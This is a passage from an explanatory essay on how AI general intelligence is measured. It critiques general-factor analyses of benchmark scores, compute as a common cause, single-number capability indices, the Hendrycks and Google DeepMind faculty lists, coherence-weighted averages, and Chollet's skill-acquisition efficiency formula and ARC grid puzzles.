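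Shared training text has a less direct effect. Models differ in how much they have learned from it, and it covers law as well as chemistry, so a model that has learned more of it should know more about both. The text alone can't explain why some models score higher than others, because it is the same for all of them.

Optimising for benchmarks could strengthen or weaken the correlations between scores on them. If some companies prepare their models more thoroughly than others for all the popular tests, models that score well on one test will tend to score well on the rest. If one company concentrates on programming and another on images, the correlation between scores in those two areas will weaken.

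### One factor in 591 models

In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, downloaded scores for 3,862 models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were slight variations on one another, and counting what is really one model dozens of times could distort the correlations, so they removed models that looked too similar, leaving 591. Two larger samples, with looser similarity rules, gave much the same results.

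The 12 tests covered subjects such as school arithmetic, algebra, history, ethics, medicine and common sense. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

Part of the difference between models and people comes from the tests themselves. Models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, and luck affects scores less on long tests, which allows higher correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also less varied than a full intelligence test, since none was spatial. But even the verbal parts of a standard intelligence test correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people, so models probably have a stronger general factor.

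Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four narrower abilities below the general factor, including fluid reasoning. The data didn't fit that model, but they did fit one with a general factor and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading. This result is weak evidence against a separate fluid-reasoning ability, because two of the three tests meant to measure fluid reasoning consisted of mathematics problems and none used unfamiliar patterns of shapes.

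For these reasons, Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than artificial general intelligence. They leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement (expertise acquired in training), but note that there may be more evidence for achievement, since the tests may not have been new to the models. They cite a challenge that the psychologist Detterman set in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Experts on human intelligence would write new IQ tests, and in the harder version the machine would have to take them without its engineers supplying data or methods for them.

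If the factor does reflect achievement, it summarises results of general intelligence (or of training that imitates it) and reveals little about causes.

### Compute as a common cause

Compute is the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model. It depends on the number of parameters, which are the model's weights, and on the amount of training text. Suppose that models differ only in compute, and that more compute improves each skill separately. Let s be the logarithm of a model's compute, measured in standard deviations from the average. If each test score is 0.9s plus some luck, any two tests correlate at:

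0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

Factor analysis would find a single factor that accounted for 81% of the variance. This is the one-factor model of human test scores with compute in place of g, and the factor would measure how much compute the developer had used.

To find out how much of a correlation comes from compute, researchers can compare models that had the same amount. If two tests correlate at r, and each correlates with compute at c, the correlation that remains is:

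(r − c²) / (1 − c²)

Controlling for size reduces the correlation between tests to zero in the example, but not in real data. Ilić and Gignac found that their general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters and at 0.81, on average, with the tests. If size affects scores only through the factor, a typical test correlates with size at 0.81 × 0.54, or 0.44. Controlling for size would then lower the average correlation between tests from 0.73 to only (0.73 − 0.19)/(1 − 0.19), or 0.67.

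That calculation understates the effect of size because it assumes a straight line, whereas the factor rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. Kearns (2026) allowed for a curve in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using scores for 4,395 models from a later version of the leaderboard on 19 kinds of puzzle, such as tracking shuffled objects and detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between puzzle types was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the scores predicted from each model's size.

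So size explains part of the pattern but far from all of it. Compute might explain more, because models of the same size can be trained on very different amounts of text. Neither study adjusted for this, and Ilić and Gignac could not get the figures for enough models to do so.

Kearns goes further, arguing that the general factor is "illusory" and best explained as a stand-in for model size. A standard analysis of the puzzle scores produced one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. In Kearns's statistical model, which lets size influence capabilities, the three largest factors had 41%, 36% and 14%. But this model also transforms the scores to allow for guessing and for the limit at 100%. With the transformation but without size, the figures were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little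 difference. The analysis also lets the factors correlate, so those correlations could still reflect a general tendency.

A general factor could be a real capacity even if it tracked compute perfectly. Hours of training might predict runners' fitness exactly, but fitness would still make them faster. Compute might improve a general capacity that raises every score, or it might improve each skill separately. If compute completely determined the capacity, scores would be uncorrelated among models with equal compute under either explanation, so controlling for compute can't distinguish the two. Kearns acknowledges that the data are observational and don't support causal conclusions.

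### A factor that may be weakening

Krakauer studied fewer models, 39 in total, but they were the main releases from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42% of the possible scores on the 14 benchmarks were available. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, with an average of 0.82.

Krakauer's measure of the general factor is the first principal component, a weighted total of the scores with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variance as possible. If there are K tests and every pair correlates at r, its share of the variance is:

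(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Five unrelated tests would give 20%, so the percentages are never close to zero. They also tend to be higher than those from factor analysis, which excludes whatever is specific to each test.

Nineteen models had scores on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in these scores. To remove the effect of release order, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and measured how far each model scored above or below it. These differences still had an average correlation of 0.71, which puts the first component's share of their variance at about 77% ((1 + 4 × 0.71)/5). Steady improvement over time therefore explains only part of the general factor's apparent strength.

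However, release date is a poor guide to compute. On Krakauer's scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4 scored 58 and Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat scored 0, although Llama 2 came out four months later. Companies release large and small models at about the same time, so removing the time trend does not remove differences in size. Krakauer had parameter counts for only 13 of the 39 models. Compute may therefore still explain much of the remaining 77%.

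Krakauer also divided the models into generations and analysed each one separately:

| Release period | Share on four tests | Share on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3 models) | – |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | – |

According to Krakauer, the factor was strongest while every company used the same method, training larger transformers on more text. It weakened as companies began to specialise, for example by training models to write code, use tools or reason at length before answering.

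The first component accounted for 92% of the variance across eight models but 64% across only four. Krakauer shuffled the scores at random to see what unrelated tests would produce. With eight models and four tests, the first component accounted for at least 61% of the variance in one of every 20 shuffles. Chance produces even higher figures with fewer models, and four models were too few for the check to work at all, so the 64% figure supports almost no conclusion.

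The fall from 92% to 77% on five tests has better support, but each figure comes from only seven models. The two percentages correspond to average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. With seven models, the 95% confidence interval for a single correlation of 0.90 is 0.46 to 0.99, and for 0.71 it is −0.09 to 0.95. Averaging ten correlations reduces this uncertainty, but less than it would if they didn't all come from the same seven models.

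Improvement over time could have contributed to this fall from 92% to 77%, although Krakauer argues that it can't explain the fall because the models in each generation came out within months of one another. The earlier generation covers 13 months and the later one only about six, and scores in competition mathematics were rising by 34 percentage points a year, so time could have raised the 92% more than the 77%. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two generations. When most models are near the top of a test, their scores have less room to differ, which can weaken correlations even if the models have not specialised.

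More recent data from a larger sample suggest that the factor is still strong. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. Pooling models of different sizes will have raised this figure, so the result doesn't rule out some specialisation. The paper treats the result partly as evidence of a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

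### Statistical or mechanistic

Krakauer calls the general factor mechanistic if it comes from a way of processing information that the models share, such as the transformer design, and statistical if it comes from shared training text or from later models being better at everything. Krakauer rejects the idea that the factor comes only from later models being better, because it remains after the time trend is removed and also appears within generations of models, but neither result rules out shared training text as the cause.

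Krakauer also tested for changes in the factor and for patterns beneath it. In one test, Krakauer added models to the sample in order of release and tracked the first component's share of the variance. That share peaked in early 2024 and then declined slightly, and a statistical test put the change point in the same period. Krakauer concedes that this test is hard to interpret because each sample contains nearly all the models in the previous one.

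Another test checked whether the component's weights changed, which would mean that general benchmark performance had come to involve a different mix of abilities. With four benchmarks, the component's direction never moved by more than one degree. With five, it turned by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, joined the sample. Krakauer sees this as a change in what general intelligence means for these systems. But removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample of 19 models turned the component by 5.6 degrees, so the change may only reflect one model's unusual profile.

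Krakauer then subtracted the first component from the scores and correlated what remained. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, including one of −0.80 between school arithmetic and graduate-level science. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with science (0.59), as did school arithmetic with programming (0.53). Krakauer interprets competition mathematics and science as tests of reasoning, and school arithmetic and programming as tests of carrying out procedures, and suggests that models improve at one partly at the expense of the other.

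Most of the negative correlations result from subtracting the first component. That component gives the five tests nearly equal weight, so the remainders of each model's five scores add up to roughly zero, and if some are positive, others must be negative. Five sets of numbers that always add up to zero and vary by similar amounts have an average correlation of about −0.25, and the actual average was −0.24. The negative correlations are therefore not evidence that models trade one ability for another, although the two positive pairs are harder to explain this way.

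Krakauer checked whether the same groups appeared in both of the middle generations. If they did, the pattern was more likely to reflect how the models work than which models happened to be in the sample. The correlation between school arithmetic and science stayed strongly negative, at −0.74 and then −0.77, but the correlation between competition mathematics and science fell from 0.92 to 0.13. Krakauer concludes that the broad division between reasoning and procedure is mechanistic, while the finer links depend on the sample.

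Seven or eight models per generation are too few to support even that conclusion with confidence. A stable pattern could also come from the training text. If companies keep using similar text, in which advanced mathematics and science often appear together, scores in the two subjects will stay correlated whatever design the models use.

### Single-number capability indices

When scores rise and fall together, one number can summarise most of them, whatever the reason. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, calculated such a number from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

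score = σ(α(C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, they would score 23% and 88%.

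The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models took enough of the same tests to connect them. This matters because benchmarks soon become so easy that they no longer separate the best models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI rescales the numbers for its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

Ho and colleagues assumed for simplicity that a single number can describe a model, though they say it can't do so fully. The errors in their predictions show where the assumption fails. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

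*Messier* (2026) ranked models on a different collection of benchmarks, and its ranking correlated with Epoch's at 0.84 across 74 models, which supports Epoch's ranking. But if compute improved every skill separately, the models with the most compute would still come near the top of both rankings. The equation would fit equally well whether C produced the scores or only summarised them.

A summary of this kind is also hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that Epoch can combine so many benchmarks only because its index isn't tied to anything outside them. Ho and colleagues tried to connect their scale to time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long those tasks take people. Their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of these horizons. This makes the scores more meaningful,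 but the two measures could be correlated because more compute raises both.

### Looking for a causal order in leaderboard data

None of these analyses shows whether improving one capability would improve another. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, tried to find out from the scores of more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks. Many models on the leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, meaning that someone trained an existing model a little more. Versions of one base model share its size and pretraining, so comparing them removes most of the differences in compute. This is a much better control than release date or size alone.

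The method first separates the differences among versions of each base into independent influences. It then looks for a set of underlying capabilities, and an order in which they affect one another, that fits all the bases at once. The strength of these effects may differ between bases, but how much each capability contributes to each benchmark score must stay the same.

Using four base models, Jin and colleagues found three capabilities, with general reasoning affecting instruction following, which in turn affects advanced mathematics. They also found that pretraining largely determines general reasoning, and that scores on one of the reasoning benchmarks follow an S-shaped curve as compute increases. These findings are consistent with compute raising many scores by improving a general capability.

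The chain depends on strong assumptions, such as that all the effects are linear. Even if the assumptions hold exactly, the method can't distinguish between several causal models that fit the data equally well. The first link is fragile, because when Jin and colleagues added two smaller base models, the first capability changed from general reasoning to a trade-off between reasoning and instruction following. The second link held up better. But people who prepare good instruction data for fine-tuning may also include good mathematics data, which could make the two scores rise together without either capability affecting the other.

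Jin and colleagues tested the second link directly by fine-tuning three models on about 500 examples of following instructions, and the models' scores on hard mathematics problems went up. The researchers suggest that some such gains come from better instruction-following rather than better mathematical reasoning. For instance, a model might already have been solving some of the problems but losing marks because its answers were in the wrong format.

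## Lists of cognitive faculties as a definition of AGI

The leaderboard studies used benchmarks written for many different purposes, and nobody had chosen them to cover general intelligence. Another approach is to start from research on the human mind, list the faculties it suggests, and find tests for each one. Hendrycks and colleagues published a definition of AGI based on this approach in October 2025, and Burnell and colleagues published Google DeepMind's framework in March 2026. Both lists have ten entries, but the entries and scoring differ.

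### Ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

Hendrycks and colleagues start from people because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They take their list from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of factor analysis. The theory combines Cattell and Horn's work on fluid and crystallised ability with John Carroll's three-layer model. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) sets out one standard version, with 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. Since the late 1990s, almost all major individually administered intelligence tests have followed the theory, openly or not.

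The 16 broad abilities include smell, touch and several kinds of movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave these out because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors, but they keep vision and hearing.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that one advantage of borrowing a theory from outside AI is that nobody can quietly narrow the list of abilities after learning which ones a system is good at. But the paper distinguishes the theory from choices that Hendrycks and colleagues made for AI, such as how to adapt and weight the tests.

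These choices affect the total. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing memories and retrieving them as two abilities worth ten points each, whereas the standard version with 16 abilities counts them as one. If they had averaged the two into one and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61% instead of 57%. They acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable.

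The definition describes tasks but doesn't come with a fixed set of questions, so anyone can test a system and grade the answers. Each ability has several parts. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, a system can earn four points for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), two each for deduction and for understanding what other people think, and one each for planning and adaptation. One question about what other people think describes a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside. Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. Because developers may have trained a model on published questions, Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to reword them or write similar ones.

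### What GPT-5's score is made of

The published scores, out of ten for each ability, are:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
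| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics are mostly acquired, and investment theory treats such abilities in people as products of fluid ability. GPT-5 scored 29 out of 30 on them. On-the-spot reasoning, working memory and long-term storage are more likely to be causes of general intelligence, and GPT-5 scored 11 out of 30 on those. Hendrycks and colleagues don't sort the abilities into causes and results, but they do make a similar contrast between abilities that benefit from vast training data and "foundational cognitive machinery".

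According to the detailed scores, GPT-5 lost ten of the other 19 points because it couldn't store anything. It lost six on working memory tasks involving sound or images, but got full marks on those involving text. It lost two on induction and one on adaptation. The adaptation task is a card-sorting test in which the system has to work out a hidden rule from feedback on its choices.

Even the induction points may have more to do with vision than with reasoning. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Matrices when given a written description of each puzzle instead of a picture. With the description, they did better than most people. Khoja and Hiscott, the first of whom helped write the definition, also describe an engineer who enlarged some visual logic puzzles without changing the logic. The models did much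 worse on the larger puzzles, though a person would hardly have noticed the difference.

If poor vision explains the lost induction points, then 18 of the 19 missing points come from a lack of lasting memory and from trouble with images and sound. The 11 out of 30 would then greatly understate how well GPT-5 reasoned about text. A low score on one faculty can reflect a weakness in another that the test also requires. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the abilities they list overlap. Understanding a film, for instance, takes vision, hearing and working memory.

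Perception also accounts for ten of the 30 points by which GPT-5 outscored GPT-4, which scored zero on both visual and auditory processing. The three acquired abilities contributed 11 points, and the three abilities more likely to be causes contributed nine.

These scores are now old. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI had released GPT-5 a year earlier. That November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used their published scores. Newer models have been given many other tests, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (September 2026) found that nobody had directly tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

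Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with a score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's article, Khoja was more confident in this forecast because of newer models. A model that still scored zero for storage couldn't get more than 90, so a score above 95 requires progress in lasting memory. Khoja and Hiscott expect that progress to take a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models, but they think ordinary engineering could close the other gaps.

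### Capability contortions

A strength in one ability can sometimes hide the lack of another. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", and their main example is the use of long contexts in place of lasting memory. A model's context window is the text it can take in at once. If a developer puts a whole program and a record of the work so far into the window, the model can answer questions about yesterday's changes as though it had lasting memory. But its weights haven't changed, so it can answer those questions only while the record stays in the window.

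Suppose the window holds 700,000 words and each day's work adds 100,000. After a week the window is full, and someone has to decide what to remove. If they remove the first day's records, the model may repeat a mistake that a colleague corrected that day. Long windows also take a lot of computation, because the model has to process a week of records to answer a question about one detail. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that so much text can also overload the model's attention. *Continual Learning* gives the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week.

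A short test may not show whether a model has stored a fact or is reading it from its context window. One of the storage tasks in the definition is to recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. If that conversation is still in the window, the model can look the address up. To test storage, the examiner has to ask in a new conversation, or after enough other work to push the address out of the window.

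Searching the internet can hide a different weakness, which is unreliable recall of what a model already knows. GPT-5 got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. On a benchmark of very specific factual questions, which models had to answer without the internet, it made something up more than 30% of the time. It will make fewer such mistakes if its harness lets it search, but its recall won't have improved. Search also doesn't give it a memory of its own experiences, although developers can adapt search to private documents.

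People use notebooks and search engines too, so it isn't obvious why a model should lose credit for using them. Burnell and colleagues are more permissive. They deliberately leave open how a system remembers, and ask only how much it can keep track of, how accurately and for how long. They would also test the whole system, including any built-in tools. By their standard, a model that used its notes as well as a person uses their memory would count as having a good memory.

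The two views need not conflict if the tests are long enough. A method that works for months is useful memory whatever its mechanism, and one that fails after a week will fail a longer test. But the harness can then greatly change the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model with different harnesses.

### Averages that penalise gaps

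When ten scores are added up, a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the total could mislead people. A system with no long-term storage could score 90 despite being badly impaired by amnesia, so they recommend publishing the full profile as well as the total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* keeps a single number but calculates it differently. It uses a family of averages in which p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

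Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on n abilities, each out of 100. When p = 1, this is the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0 the formula is replaced by its limit, the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean. Suppose one system scores 50 on both of two abilities, and another scores 90 and 10:

| | Scores of 50 and 50 | Scores of 90 and 10 |
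|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 50 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 50 | 30 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 50 | 18 |

The coherence score is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. It lowers GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 to 24 (the paper uses 58, not 57, as GPT-5's ordinary average).

GPT-5's score of 24 depends heavily on how the formula treats zeros. A single zero makes both the geometric and the harmonic mean zero, so the paper replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If it had replaced them with 1 out of 100, GPT-5 would have scored about 36. Yet a system that scored 1% for memory storage would be hardly any more useful than one that scored 0%.

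The paper also describes a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 whose storage score rises from 0 to 30 while the other nine scores stay the same. Its ordinary average would rise by three points, but its coherence score would more than double, to about 55. The jump in coherence results from how that score is calculated, so it isn't evidence that memory is a cause of general intelligence.

Penalising every gap gives misleading scores for some people. A blind person who scored 100 on nine abilities and zero on visual processing would have an ordinary average of 90 but a coherence score of about 38. Yet blind people can learn law, raise children and run companies, and they clearly have general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, although each one probably helps. The formula also penalises a lack of vision as much as a lack of long-term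 storage, even though lacking storage might limit a system far more.

To support the measure, the paper notes that the measure's scores are close to results on hard reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5's score of 24 is closer than its ordinary average of 58 to the 10% and 18% that two versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. GPT-4's score of 7 is close to the roughly 6% it scored on another benchmark. This is weak evidence, because the paper uses a different benchmark for each model, and scores on any benchmark depend on how hard its designers made it. Scores on an easier set of puzzles could have matched the ordinary average.

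The idea behind the measure is still plausible. In people, a poor working memory can limit reasoning, as it does in process overlap theory. But whether a weak faculty limits the others is a causal question, and the answer may differ for each faculty. Researchers have to find the answer by other means before a formula can express it.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues draw on a wider range of evidence than correlations between test scores, including experiments, brain imaging, computer models of thought and studies of patients. Eight of their faculties are basic:

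- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech, movements and other outputs
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing about one's own thinking and being able to monitor and control it
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite, because they use several basic faculties together.

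Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they list learning separately from memory. A system that recalls old facts but can't take in new ones has a problem with learning, while one that takes in a new fact and later loses it has a problem with memory. They count knowledge as part of memory.

Under the proposed framework, testers evaluate a system in three stages. They first give it a wide range of tasks for each faculty, keeping the questions private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent group checks the results. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system that beat 730 out of 1,000 people at reasoning would be at the 73rd percentile. The result is ten percentiles, one for each faculty, with no overall score.

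The paper profiles only imaginary systems, because many of the tests don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues find the largest gaps in testing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. A profile built from existing benchmarks would therefore be least reliable on these faculties, including learning, which is perhaps the most obvious candidate for a cause of general intelligence.

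Comparing a system with the human median on each faculty sets a higher standard than it seems to, because few people are above the median on every faculty. Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the median on even one of the ten faculties has significant cognitive weaknesses, and that one above the median on all ten can match at least half of the people in the sample. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. If every pair correlated at 0.5, which is about the figure for human mental tests, one in 11 would be. About ten in every 11 people would then have significant cognitive weaknesses by this standard, although almost all of them have general intelligence.

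Hendrycks and colleagues also set a demanding standard. They explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not just a college graduate. A system that reaches either standard would have a strong claim to human-level breadth. But most people fall short of both and still have general intelligence, so a system that falls short might have it too.

### Whether the lists identify causes

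Both lists include likely causes of general intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, but listing a faculty doesn't show that it is a cause. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part, a causal claim that their scores don't test. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics with no long-term storage, so completely lacking one faculty doesn't limit every ability. Lacking long-term storage may still limit work that takes weeks, but the mathematics questions don't require such work.

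Burnell and colleagues follow *Levels of AGI*, Google DeepMind's earlier framework, in judging systems by their capabilities and not their processes. They do this to avoid favouring any particular way of building a system. If they required a memory that worked like the brain's, for example, they might reject a machine that remembered well by other means.

A faculty can be a cause of general intelligence even when its definition leaves out the mechanism. For example, keeping track of information for months may help a system learn a new job, however it does this. But if engineers don't know how the system remembers, they can't tell which part of it to change, or whether it would remember as well outside the test. Hendrycks and colleagues try to reduce this problem by testing many narrow abilities separately, which makes it harder for a system to use one ability to make up for another. They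 still judge the system by its answers, though, and it might produce the right ones in an unexpected way.

Both lists also come from research on humans, and machines' abilities may divide up differently. Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human thought probably won't matter for AI, and that AI systems will probably have abilities people lack. Some systems can already sense distances with lasers, and language models take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it. For these reasons, Burnell and colleagues present their list as a starting point.

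The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory is also limited as a guide to causes because, like the general factor, it rests mainly on correlations. A test may also measure something different when a machine takes it. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites research that ranked language models by their results on psychological tests designed for people. These rankings didn't match rankings of the models by their behavior on related tasks, and for sexism and racism the order was reversed. Those two tests concern attitudes, so the results don't show that tests of ability fail in the same way, but they are a reason to check.

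The lists also mix causes with their results. Google DeepMind's list includes problem solving alongside reasoning and memory, although the paper describes it as the result of using such faculties together. An improvement in reasoning could therefore raise two of the ten scores. The paper does label the composite faculties, but its memory category is a bigger problem because it includes knowledge of law and medicine as well as the ability to remember new events. A model that learned a lot of law in training could get credit for memory without being able to store anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this by scoring knowledge and storage separately, but they give both the same weight as abilities such as mathematics, which people acquire mostly by study.

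A list may include results for practical reasons. Someone deciding whether to use a system for legal work wants to measure its knowledge of law as well as its ability to learn it. Burnell and colleagues include the composite faculties to find out whether a system can combine the basic ones, which testing each one separately wouldn't show. A list made for these purposes can describe a system well without explaining what causes its abilities.

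Burnell and colleagues make some testable predictions. They expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle in complicated dealings with people. They see good theoretical reasons to expect each of the ten faculties to matter for some kinds of practical work, but acknowledge that researchers have yet to demonstrate this.

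## Tests of how efficiently a system learns

Google DeepMind's researchers found that learning was one of the faculties with the largest gaps in testing. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) had already proposed a test of learning and argued that learning is more than just one of ten faculties. It describes intelligence as a process that produces skills, and a skill as only the output of that process. An engineer who works out how to answer one type of IQ question and writes the method as a program has shown intelligence, but the program is no more intelligent than the paper on which a mathematician writes a proof.

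### Buying skill

A developer can make a system more skilled without improving its ability to learn. Chollet writes that developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge, as IBM's engineers did for Deep Blue, or with data. For example, a program could store every situation it meets in a video game with a good response, and handle each new situation by looking up the most similar one. It would play badly at first, but the developer could keep running the game until almost every possible situation had a close match in the table. The program would then play well, but it would have gained nothing that helps with a different game. The program would resemble Block's table of conversations, except that someone could actually build it for a simple game.

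Real systems can have the same weakness. OpenAI trained a program called Five on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2, and it beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, it took only days for people well below champion level to find reliable ways to win. Five also played only a restricted version, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet concludes that skill at a task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task is to learn new skills across a broad range of tasks.

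### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. For a single task, the idea is roughly:

efficiency = (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over a set of tasks, called the scope:

I = average over tasks T of [w · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)]

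θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and w is how much we value solving it. C is a curriculum, or one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula after which the system reaches θ, so a system that succeeds half the time gets about half the credit.

The other three terms are shares of the information in a solution. H(S) is the length of the shortest program S that solves the task, and H(S | B) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given B.

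- Priors, P, are the share of the solution that the system already has at the start: [H(S) − H(S | starting system)] / H(S).
- Experience, E, is the relevant new information that training offers at each step, added up over all the steps and divided by H(S). If a slow learner has to meet the same fact five times before absorbing it, that fact counts five times.
- Generalisation difficulty, GD, is the share of the solution that the system still has to come up with, given its starting state and the shortest program that handles the training situations perfectly: H(S | training program, starting system) / H(S). If what worked in training also works in the test, GD is zero.

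Suppose that two systems, A and B, learn a card game and end up playing it equally well. Both start with 10% of the solution, and the test games require them to go well beyond the practice games, so GD is 0.5. A absorbs everything relevant from one set of practice games, which supplies 40% of the solution. B has to go through the same set five times. A third system, C, plays just as well because its developer wrote the whole strategy into it. Setting θ and w to 1 gives:

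| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| C | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tournament between the three would end in a draw. By Chollet's definition, though, A is about four times as intelligent as B at this one game, and C isn't intelligent at all.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a given job, so the formula is more useful as a guide to what a test has to control. It also defines intelligence relative to a range of tasks, and Chollet thinks even human intelligence is fairly specialised. For instance, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one.

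The formula defines intelligence as efficient learning and skill as its output, so no experiment could show that skill causes intelligence instead. Chollet claims only that this definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition. The formula doesn't distinguish between a system with a single way of learning that works for everything and one with a hundred separate ways that each work for one kind of task, since both could produce the same average. In its basic form, it also assumes that a system starts each task without what it learned from the last. That excludes cases such as reading, where one acquired skill makes it easier to acquire others, although Chollet notes that the formula could be extended to cover lifelong learning.

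### Grid puzzles

Chollet's paper introduced a test that researchers now call ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a line until it hits an obstacle and bounces off. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to construct the second, choosing its size and the colour of every square. The original test allowed three attempts.

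The test is designed to keep priors and experience about the same for everyone, so that differences in score reflect differences in efficiency, but it doesn't calculate the formula. Everyone sees the same few examples. The puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from birth or very early childhood. This includes the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, as well as small numbers and simple geometry. The puzzles involve no language or facts about the world. Every puzzle is different, and the test includes 200 private ones so that developers can't solve them in advance. In 2019, the evidence that people could do the puzzles was thin. Three people with high IQs tried them, and at least one of them solved each puzzle.

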